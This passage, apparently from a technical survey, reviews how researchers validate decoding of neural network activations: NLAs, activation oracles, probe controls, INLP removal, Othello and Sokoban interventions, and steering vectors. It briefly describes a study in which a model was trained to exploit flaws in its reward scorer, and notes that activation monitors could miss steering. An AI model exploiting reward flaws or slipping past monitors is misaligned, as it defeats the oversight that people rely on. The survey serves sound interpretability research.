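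The loss can also fail to reward true information. If *h* and the reconstruction *u* both have length 1, then ‖*h* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2 *h*·*u*. The best *u* points in the direction of μ, the average of all activations that fit the description, and the expected loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that correctly narrows it down to east or west leaves the average at zero, so the expected loss is still 2. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the reconstructor to remove noise from activations, a task where ruling out north and south helps. In three models, this limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

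It is less clear whether better reconstruction causes more invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In reruns by Lek and colleagues, FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Their judge is also given only the text before the activation, so it may count a correct description of what the target is about to write as unsupported.

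### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical preprint, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, which a false description can do as well as a true one. Another preprint, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), cites an experiment by Chalnev, who had independently developed a similar method. His decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ten independent yes-or-no clues are enough to pick one candidate from 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A decoder that always wrote "Anna" for one group of names and "Sarah" for another would provide one such clue without getting any name right. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately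 than the decoder did.

A more direct test changes one claim at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The preprint includes a case where the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted claims, and found that deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. They trust broad themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

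### Giving the decoder only the text

Even a true description may tell researchers nothing about the target beyond what they could learn by reading its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about facts, such as the currency of the United States. They compared a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the input text and no activations. They also tested Patchscopes, a method that inserts one activation into an untrained copy of the model. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

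| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder, all activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

This baseline is much stronger than one that uses only surface features, because it has all of a language model's knowledge. Because of the tie, we can't tell from these questions whether the LatentQA decoder uses information encoded in the target model.

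Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama. The Llama averaged 0.64 on the same questions, compared with 0.61 for a LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. A text decoder could therefore succeed by working out the input and answering from information stored in its own weights. Much of an activation oracle's training consists of predicting nearby text, which is explicit practice at working out the input.

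### Whose knowledge is it?

To separate what the target model knew from what the decoder knew, Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the target on biographies of invented people. The LatentQA decoder got 72% of the people's countries right when their attributes matched their names, 3% when the attributes were shuffled among the people, and none when the names and countries were made up. The decoder had evidently been guessing countries from names.

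In the reverse experiment, the decoder was fine-tuned on made-up biographies that the target had not been trained on. It then gave the answer from the biography 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But the target had no information about these people, so the answers can only have come from the decoder.

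The decoder may not be the only cause of the low scores in the first experiment. In a related version with at most ten answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so the highest achievable score may be low, at least for the prompts and layers tested.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test, because the original dataset wasn't public. Their oracles had never trained on the biographies. On open models, they got about 14% of attributes right, compared with 5% for untrained copies. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35% right. Many attributes were shared by only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of this. The oracles seem to get some information that is not in the input, but not much. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of the questions correctly.

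The same question arises for one NLA result. Anthropic trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described supposed flaws in the system that scores the model's answers, and then trained it to exploit those flaws. NLA descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the study, even on unrelated prompts. The NLA's training text never mentioned the study, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the model already trained on those documents, so it could have named the study from memory. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary model would show how often that happens. The test with secret words avoids this problem because the oracle came from the original model, which had never been trained on the words.

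### Other activations, or none

Another control uses the description of a different input. Lek and colleagues choose one that is closely related but has a different answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, differ in who lent the book. They calculate

separation = log [*p*(correct answer | right description) / *p*(correct answer | other description)]

A description that says only that someone lent a book scores zero, however well it captures the topic. Reinforcement learning raised the separation from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. After training, the right description typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the other description did, though part of this ratio may come from the other description making the wrong answer more likely. The descriptions clearly contain details of the particular input, even though most of their claims are unsupported.

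Researchers should also test a question-answering decoder on the same questions without activations, because a question can reveal its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed the scores of their question-answering decoders by up to ten percentage points. An NLA gets no question, but running its verbaliser on an average activation would show which claims the verbaliser makes by default.

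Baselines can fail for reasons unrelated to the activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA could not be reproduced from its released code and checkpoint. The preprint gives no score for LatentQA because a broken baseline would have made the preprint's own method look better.

The text-only baseline also depends on how capable the model reading the text is. In the preprint *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. So the descriptions helped Qwen report information it couldn't readily state, though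 a stronger model could infer it from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that scores on the book's period and on the methods used to solve maths problems improved for the first 100 training steps and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with details more useful to the reconstructor.

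## Testing whether the network uses the decoded state

Researchers test whether a network uses a decoded state by removing or changing that state in the activations and observing the effect on the network's behavior. These experiments need controls as much as decoding does, because a badly designed edit can make a network appear not to use a state it depends on, or to use one it never computed.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

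Networks can encode properties that don't help with their training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They made tense useless for this task by building a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. They built similar sets for singular subjects and for singular objects, and compared each network with one trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

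They then decoded the property from both networks with a small MLP (guessing gives 50%). The table shows the results for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states:

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 |

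Across four architectures, keeping the property constant lowered the score by at most 2.6 points. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When this network started with random word vectors instead, its score for tense dropped from 82% to 61%. That was still above chance, and whether tense had varied in training again made almost no difference.

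The control was imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically, and their method agreed with existing labels in only 88–89% of cases, so some variation probably remained. A second experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* further along in half of the strings at random. A probe could tell whether a string contained a *c* much more often than chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded less about the *c*. Spare capacity therefore seems to partly explain why networks encode information they don't need, and ordinary training doesn't reward them for removing it.

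### Removing a property

If a network relies on a property, it should do worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They removed grammatical properties from its final hidden states with a method called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier with weights *W* to predict the property from the hidden state.
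2. Replace each hidden state *h* with *P h*, where *P* is a projection chosen so that *W P* = 0. The classifier now gives the same answer for every word.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

They passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting any large part of the hidden state lowers accuracy. They also ran a second control, in which they added the property's true labels as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal must have deleted other information besides the property.

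Without any removal, BERT is right about 94% of the time when it can see the word. The table shows what happened after removal:

| Property | Decoding accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, property removed (%) | Words right, random directions removed (%) | Words right, labels given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
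| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

(Retraining with the labels adds three or four points even when nothing has been removed, which is why some figures in the last column exceed 94%.)

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of decodable but unused information. A linear probe finds them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing them does not hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in an earlier layer, which their experiment can't rule out because it tests only whether the final step depends on a property.

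Coarse parts of speech are the clearest example of information that BERT uses. Removing them lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by only four. The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count them as important too. Removing grammatical relations takes out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states. That leaves only 30, so removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage. When the researchers masked the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal.

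They also report that a property's decoding accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on it (rank correlation of about 0.09). But with only six properties, the correlation would have to reach roughly 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a high decoding score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

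### Checking that the information is gone

Many studies remove only the direction that their probe found:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*) *ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Jiang tested whether removing this direction removes the information, using small networks that track a running state, such as parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). Jiang then trained a new probe on the edited hidden states, and it did as well as the original in every case. For one network on parity, accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after it.

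The reason is that a hidden state can store the same information more than once. Suppose it stores a bit *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read *y*. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs *y*, because *y* is still in the hidden state in both cases.

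Jiang then repeated the tests with INLP, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer. On parity and on a task about rearranging three objects, removing single directions had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing whole subspaces eliminated 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. Testing only single directions would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that these networks do not use the state, when they depend on it heavily.

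A large drop in accuracy still doesn't prove that the network needs the information itself. After Jiang removed 100 directions from one type of recurrent network, a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy, yet the network had lost about 97% of its above-chance accuracy. The network evidently couldn't use the information that was left, so the experiment shows only that it depends on the deleted directions.

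In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions from a layer's hidden states reduced a new probe's accuracy at decoding parity to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network performed as well as before. The network may not have needed parity at that layer, or it may have stored parity in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't detect.

These experiments also show that the best layer for decoding can differ from the layer where removing the decoded direction does the most damage. In a pretrained language model that Jiang fine-tuned on nesting depth, the probe did best in the last of twelve layers, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 points. In a second model with 24 layers, removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 0.7 points in the last layer, where decoding accuracy was 99%, and by 46 points four layers earlier.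 Single-direction removal is suitable for this narrower comparison because it measures how much disturbing one direction lowers performance.

An even simpler mistake is to decode one set of activations and edit another. Jiang points out that some software returns a Mamba layer's own contribution separately from the running total it is added to, so an experimenter can easily train the probe on the previous layer's state and get no error message.

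### Changing one square of an Othello board

Removing a state can show that the network depends on something. Changing the state to a particular alternative is more informative, because the experimenter can predict exactly how the output should change. *Emergent World Representations* describes this test for Othello-GPT:

1. Take an unfinished game and choose a square, for example E6, which holds a white disc. Let *B*′ be the same board with a black disc on E6, and work out the legal moves on *B*′ from the rules.
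2. Run the network as far as the fourth layer and take the hidden state *x* at the latest move.
3. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust *x* until the decoder reports *B*′. The adjustment is *x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* is the decoder's cross-entropy on *B*′ and α is the step size. Training a decoder works the same way, except that it changes the decoder's weights.
4. Pass the edited state to the next layer. That layer also takes in information from earlier moves, whose hidden states still describe the old board, so it partly undoes the edit. Repeat step 3 there and in every later layer.
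5. Take the network's *N* highest-ranked moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on *B*′. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a simple addition, *x* ← *x* + α*d*, in each layer. Here *d* is the linear decoder's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. Besides flipping discs, this let them erase a disc from the board. Each row of the table is an average over 1,000 positions:

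| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, board reachable in play | Gradient | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, board unreachable in play | Gradient | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors means that the predictions were entirely correct for at least 94% of positions. Both lists contain *N* moves, so each illegal move in the predicted list takes the place of a legal one, and any position with errors has at least two. The unreachable boards are a particularly hard test, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them and the network can't have seen them in training.

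Both papers mainly compare the edited network with the unedited one. A random edit of the same size would show how much merely disturbing the hidden state changes the predictions. Such a disturbance is unlikely to explain these results, however, because a random edit would have to produce the exact set of legal moves for a board with one altered square. The experimenters also trained their decoders only to read the board and didn't select directions for their effect on the predicted moves.

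Using the same method, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction for "this disc has just been flipped". This reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses that information too, although the edit is less reliable. They also edited 1,000 positions from late in the game, when the network may have a shortcut to the legal moves. The average was only 0.11 errors, so the network still uses the board state at that stage.

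### A board that the network ignores

Smaller Othello networks can encode much of the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes networks trained with one to eight layers. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear decoders read the board from the first layer about equally well whatever the network's total depth, and they got 90.8% of squares right in the eight-layer network.

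To test whether the network uses the decoded state, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They played the second move, edited a single layer so that the decoder's output matched the board after the first move, and checked whether the network's scores for the following move became similar to those it gives after the first. This worked in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, mostly early in the game. The edit had no clear effect in the one-layer network or in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, although decoders classified 99.5% of squares correctly in those two layers.

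A likely explanation is that a network needs further computation to turn a board into a list of legal moves. It has to check whether a new disc would trap a line of opposing discs, which no weighted sum of the squares can do. Only the output step remains after the last layer, and it is essentially one weighted sum per move, so a board that first appears there is too late to be useful. In the eight-layer network, the later layers seem to use a board that earlier layers have already computed, and the copy that can be decoded after the last layer seems to be left over.

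As with any failed edit, another way of changing the hidden state might have worked. But the results are consistent enough to make the choice of layer important, because a researcher who looked only for the highest decoding score could easily pick a layer where the network no longer uses the board state.

### Rewriting the plan of a Sokoban agent

The same approach works on some agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent must push boxes onto marked squares. It can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes decoding two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a route.

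The researchers then added the decoder's weight vectors to the agent's memory at chosen squares, in levels with both a short and a long route to the same result. They could make the agent take the long route by discouraging the short one and encouraging the long one.

A decoder might infer the agent's route from the layout of the level, because a competent agent will usually take a sensible route. This objection is stronger for plans than for boards. The edits answer it because they change only the memory, not the layout, so if the agent's route changes with them, the memory must influence where it goes.

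### How flexible the edit may be

For Othello, the researchers edited hidden states with a decoder that they had trained only to read them. In a family of methods called *causal abstraction*, researchers instead train the edit itself. They propose an algorithm that the network might be using, such as "work out the row, then rule out north if it is the top row", and look for a part of the hidden state that plays the role of each variable. The test has four steps:

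1. Run the network on two inputs and convert both hidden states with an invertible function φ.
2. In the first converted state, replace the part that should hold the variable with the same part of the second.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with that variable exchanged.

The share of successful exchanges is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. Most researchers restrict φ to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, the test can match any network to any algorithm. Their proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden states and that suitable hidden states exist for every output.

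They confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An untrained model can't do this, but with a flexible φ the exchanges succeeded 100% of the time.

This can happen with the network from the opening example, which only copies the walker's steps into its hidden state. A flexible φ can compute the row from the copied steps and put it in a separate coordinate. When the experimenter exchanges that coordinate's value for "top row", φ⁻¹ can return any hidden state for which the network happens not to predict north. The exchange then succeeds because of what φ and φ⁻¹ compute, not because the network uses the row.

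Restricting φ to linear functions prevents this, but it also rules out any state that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex φ may be. They found that simpler functions became sufficient for perfect exchanges as the language models trained. This suggests that researchers could run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and make φ simpler until that copy fails. If the trained network still passes, its success can't come from φ alone.

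Even linear edits can work for the wrong reason. Jiang cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, which found that an edit can change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway, so that the output changes just as if the network had been using the decoded feature. In the single-author preprint *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) cites a useful standard from earlier work on language, by which a good intervention changes one factor, leaves the others as intact as possible, and is judged against a prediction of how behaviour should change. The Othello edits meet the last requirement very well. It is harder to know whether they leave everything else intact, although the near-perfect lists of legal moves suggest that they don't disturb the other squares much.

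### Steering that decoders miss

An edit can also make a network produce an answer that decoders fail to find. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author, studied *function vectors*, which make a language model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf added each vector to the hidden state on new prompts without examples.

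To look for the answer, Nadaf used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself. The answer counted as decodable if it was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for more than 10% of examples in some layer, and steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. The table covers 12 tasks on six models:

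| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find answers that were decodable where steering failed, but the opposite was more common. In the most striking case, adding a vector to the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B made it name the right capital 88% of the time, although the lens never found the capital in more than 5.6% of cases. MLP probes, checked against random labels, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases in the table. The other five remained unreadable. (In a separate analysis the preprint counts 14 such cases instead of ten, apparently because it scores a task about sentiment differently there.)

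The decoders and the vectors deal with different information, which helps explain these results. The decoding tests measured whether the *answer* could be read from hidden states produced by prompts without examples or steering. In the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output, so a low score there means that the unsteered model wasn't about to give the answer. The vector probably specifies which *task* to do, and the later layers then compute the answer. Nadaf reaches a similar conclusion, having found that the vectors themselves translate into meaningless tokens when passed through the output step.

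Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens reading counted only if it gave the capital's first token as the very next token. A model that writes another token before the capital would pass the first test and could fail the second. This might explain why, even with steering, the lens found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases in any layer, while the model answered correctly 88% of the time. If the last layer is included, those two figures are otherwise hard to reconcile.

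The five unreadable cases also don't prove that no decoder could work, because each task had only 60 to 95 word pairs, which is very little data for training a probe. The results do show that failing to decode an answer from a layer is poor evidence that editing the layer can't change the answer. Monitoring decoded answers in the middle layers could therefore miss steering.

### When a decodable state is a representation

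Neuroscientists face the same problems with brain recordings. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They object that an experimenter's classifier may rely on differences that the rest of the brain never detects. They want researchers to link decoding results to behaviour. For instance, if a classifier uses brain activity to separate pictures of animals from other pictures, people should respond faster to pictures that evoke activity further from the classifier's boundary.

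In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Decoders test the first condition, and interventions test the second.

Something that carries information is a representation only if it can also be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke without a fire isn't a mistake. A map can show a bridge that isn't there, and a driver who trusts it will take the wrong road. If Othello-GPT represents the board, its hidden state should sometimes encode a white disc as black, and the network should then predict the moves that would be legal if the disc were black.

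Editing the hidden state creates errors of this kind on purpose. To find natural ones, researchers could collect the squares where the decoder disagrees with the true board. If the network's predicted moves fit the decoded board, the network has misrepresented the position, but if they fit the true board, the mistake is probably the decoder's. A decoder that gets 99.6% of squares right still makes about 15,000 mistakes over 1,000 games of 60 moves, so there would be plenty of cases to check. Beckmann and colleagues explained wrong turns in Manhattan as errors in the network's representation of the current state, saying that it has a good map but loses track of the taxi.

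## Validating a metric where the answer is known

Researchers can check a decoding score the way they would check any measuring instrument, by applying it to cases where they already know the answer. Small simulated environments suit this purpose because the experimenter controls what a network receives and can calculate what it needs to know. A good score should pass five tests:

- It is high when the hidden state definitely contains the environment state.
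- It is low when the hidden state can't contain it.
- It falls as the experimenter removes information.
- It supports the same conclusion with any reasonable decoder.
- It predicts something besides itself, such as how well the network does its task.

A score can pass one test and fail another. For example, the Game of Life score was close to 1 for some well-trained networks, but predicting a blank board can also earn some credit when few cells are alive.

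Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran versions of the first two tests on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. When they gave two of their systems the true velocities as an extra input, the decoder's velocity error fell to 1–2% of the shuffled-target control's error. When the input was a single video frame, which can't show velocity, the error was about 130% of the control's. Both changes are in the right direction, but an ideal metric would have given 100% for the single frame, so an error somewhat above 100% indicates only a lack of information.

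The third test requires a prediction of how fast the score should fall. Suppose a layer stores a coordinate with variance 1 in a single unit, and the experimenter adds independent noise with variance σ² to that unit. The best linear decoder then has

R² = 1 / (1 + σ²)

so the score should drop to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 as σ² rises to 0.25, 1 and 4. If the layer stores the coordinate in 16 units, each with its own noise, a decoder can average them, and R² is still 0.94 when σ² is 1. A score that barely moves may therefore reflect redundant storage, not a faulty metric. Removing the information from the network's input avoids this ambiguity.

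### Checking the measurement before the result

A low decoding score means little unless the decoder can find the state in a network that has it. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) included this kind of check in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, although they measured how networks respond to further training rather than what they encode. They tested whether a network's training history predicts this response better than its current state does. To measure the response, they trained copies of small networks on a new task for 100 steps and recorded how much the loss fell.

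The measurement had to meet two requirements set before the runs. Repeated measurements had to agree closely (an intraclass correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the measurement had to detect a deliberate change to the network's weights. This change multiplied the weights going into some units by a factor and divided the weights coming out by the same factor, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters how it responds to training.

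The first attempt failed both requirements. For one type of new task, agreement was only 0.781, and the median effect of the deliberate change was 0.205, below the required 0.25. Hofmann and Mäder therefore recorded their hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected. When they made the change progressively stronger, the median effect rose from 0.208 to 0.684 and then 1.447, and averaging three measurements raised agreement to 0.940. They interpreted the main result, that training history did not improve the predictions, only after this revised check. In the revised check, the measurement detected large differences, but it could still miss small ones.

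### A machine whose state the experimenter knows

Allchin's experiments on steering hidden machines include a comparable check for decoding, though they come from a single-author preprint. Each machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for how each symbol it receives changes its state. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of picking the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control, and how many steps remain, but never the state. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

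Allchin can calculate the best achievable reward by working backwards from the end. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the chance of success in state *q* with *r* steps left, and let *q*ₐ be the state that symbol *a* leads to:

*V*(*q*, 0) = 1 if *q* is accepting, otherwise 0

*V*(*q*, *r*) = ½ maxₐ *V*(*q*ₐ, *r* − 1) + ½ meanₐ *V*(*q*ₐ, *r* − 1)

The parity machine accepts if the number of 1s is even. With one step left, an agent in control can always choose the symbol that makes the count even, and a random symbol does so half the time. Both states are therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Since they are worth the same, earlier choices don't matter, and the best success rate is 0.75 for episodes of any length. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the best reward.

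In the mod-3 machine, the symbols are the binary digits of a number, and the state is the remainder when that number is divided by 3. The machine accepts if the remainder is 0. Random play earns 0.48 of the best reward.

The table gives the agents' rewards as a share of the best achievable, and a linear decoder's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A2C and PPO are standard methods for training agents from rewards, and Allchin chose A2C as a weak method. "Broadcast" gives every step equal credit for the final reward, and "discounted" gives earlier steps less. Each agent's figures are averages over five networks.

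| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: decoder's gain | Mod 3: reward | Mod 3: decoder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Directly on the true states | – | about +0.46 | – | about +0.60 |

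The last row is the supervised test of whether the architecture can track the state. Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network to output the true state, and it was right 100% of the time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The A2C agents therefore scored low because they didn't learn to track parity, not because such a network can't.

On parity, the reward provides an independent check on the decoder. The agent's information about parity affects the outcome only when the agent controls the last step. If it then picks the right symbol with probability *a*, its success rate is ½*a* + ¼. The agents trained with PPO and discounted credit had a normalised reward of 0.80, or a success rate of 0.60, so *a* is 0.70, which is 20 percentage points better than guessing and equal to the decoder's gain. The exact match is partly luck, because both figures have margins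 of about 0.11 and the decoder's gain covers all steps, not just the last. But the two measures also agree for the two A2C versions, where both indicate that the agents have almost no information about parity.

The mod-3 results show how an agent's behaviour can distort a score. Agents trained with PPO and broadcast credit earned 96% of the best reward, yet the decoder's gain was only 0.34, compared with about 0.60 for networks trained on the true states. A successful agent steers the machine towards remainder 0, which makes the most common state easier to guess and leaves the decoder less room to improve on that guess. Networks that received the true state as an extra training target while learning to steer reached only 0.36, so a gain of 0.34 is nearly perfect by that standard.

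Training A2C for five times as long raised its reward on mod 3 from 0.51 to 0.95 and its decoding score from +0.02 to +0.34. Neither measure changed on parity, where the decoding score stayed near zero. The decoding score thus rose only when the agents learned to steer the machine.

### Machines that never forget

Allchin then tested whether a machine's structure predicts which states agents fail to learn. In a *permutation automaton*, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 changes nothing. An agent that forgets a single early symbol therefore can't know the current state. In a machine that tracks only the last symbol, by contrast, each new symbol determines the state regardless of what came before.

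Five agents trained on each of 153 randomly generated machines with three to seven states. Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state the decoder achieves. A machine counts as a decoding failure if average recovery is below 0.5. Otherwise, the next check is whether the agents earn at least 85% of the best reward.

| Type of machine | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | State recovered, high reward |
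|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The decoder test fails for 83% of the permutation automata, compared with 40% of the others. Networks trained on the true states could track all of these machines, so the architecture probably doesn't explain the failures. Allchin suggests that random symbols obscure how early choices affect the final reward. On parity, a single random symbol at the end is enough, so the agent gets little evidence that keeping count was useful.

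The result also holds with other decoders and thresholds. An MLP decoder recovered the state in only three of the 106 failures. With recovery thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, the failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%. The agents earned at least 85% of the best reward in only two of the 106 failures, so when the decoder couldn't recover the state, the agents' behavior usually didn't reflect it either.

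A high decoding score is a much poorer guide to reward. On a machine that accepts sequences ending in 1000, the decoder's gain was 0.62, but agents earned only 41% of the best reward. Agents also did badly on a machine that checks the digits of a product barcode, but there the gain was 0.03. The decoding gain separates these two failures, which rewards alone can't do. This is useful because an agent whose hidden states don't encode the environment state needs different training from one that encodes it but chooses bad actions.

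Even then, a network may not use a state that can be decoded from it. On a similar machine, which accepts sequences ending in 101, Allchin edited the hidden state along the decoder's direction and counted how often the agent switched to the predicted action. In two of the five networks, the switch was no more common than with random edits of the same size (4–7% of cases). In the other three, it was more common, occurring up to 47% of the time.

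### Good decoding, bad predictions

Some agents also need to predict how the state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied three such systems, the latent world models DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Each encodes observations into a hidden state and then, without new observations, predicts the hidden state after a series of actions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from rewards. LeWM learns only to predict its next hidden state, and a separate planning procedure chooses the actions.

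Write *r*(*s*) for the hidden state that encodes environment state *s*, *f* for the true dynamics, and *f̂* for the learned ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if different environment states always have different hidden states, and if

*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

for every state *s* and action *a*. In words, predicting the next hidden state gives the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding what happens. Their measure of this, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), is the R² between the hidden state predicted *H* steps ahead and the one encoded from the actual observations. A faithful model scores 100% at every *H*.

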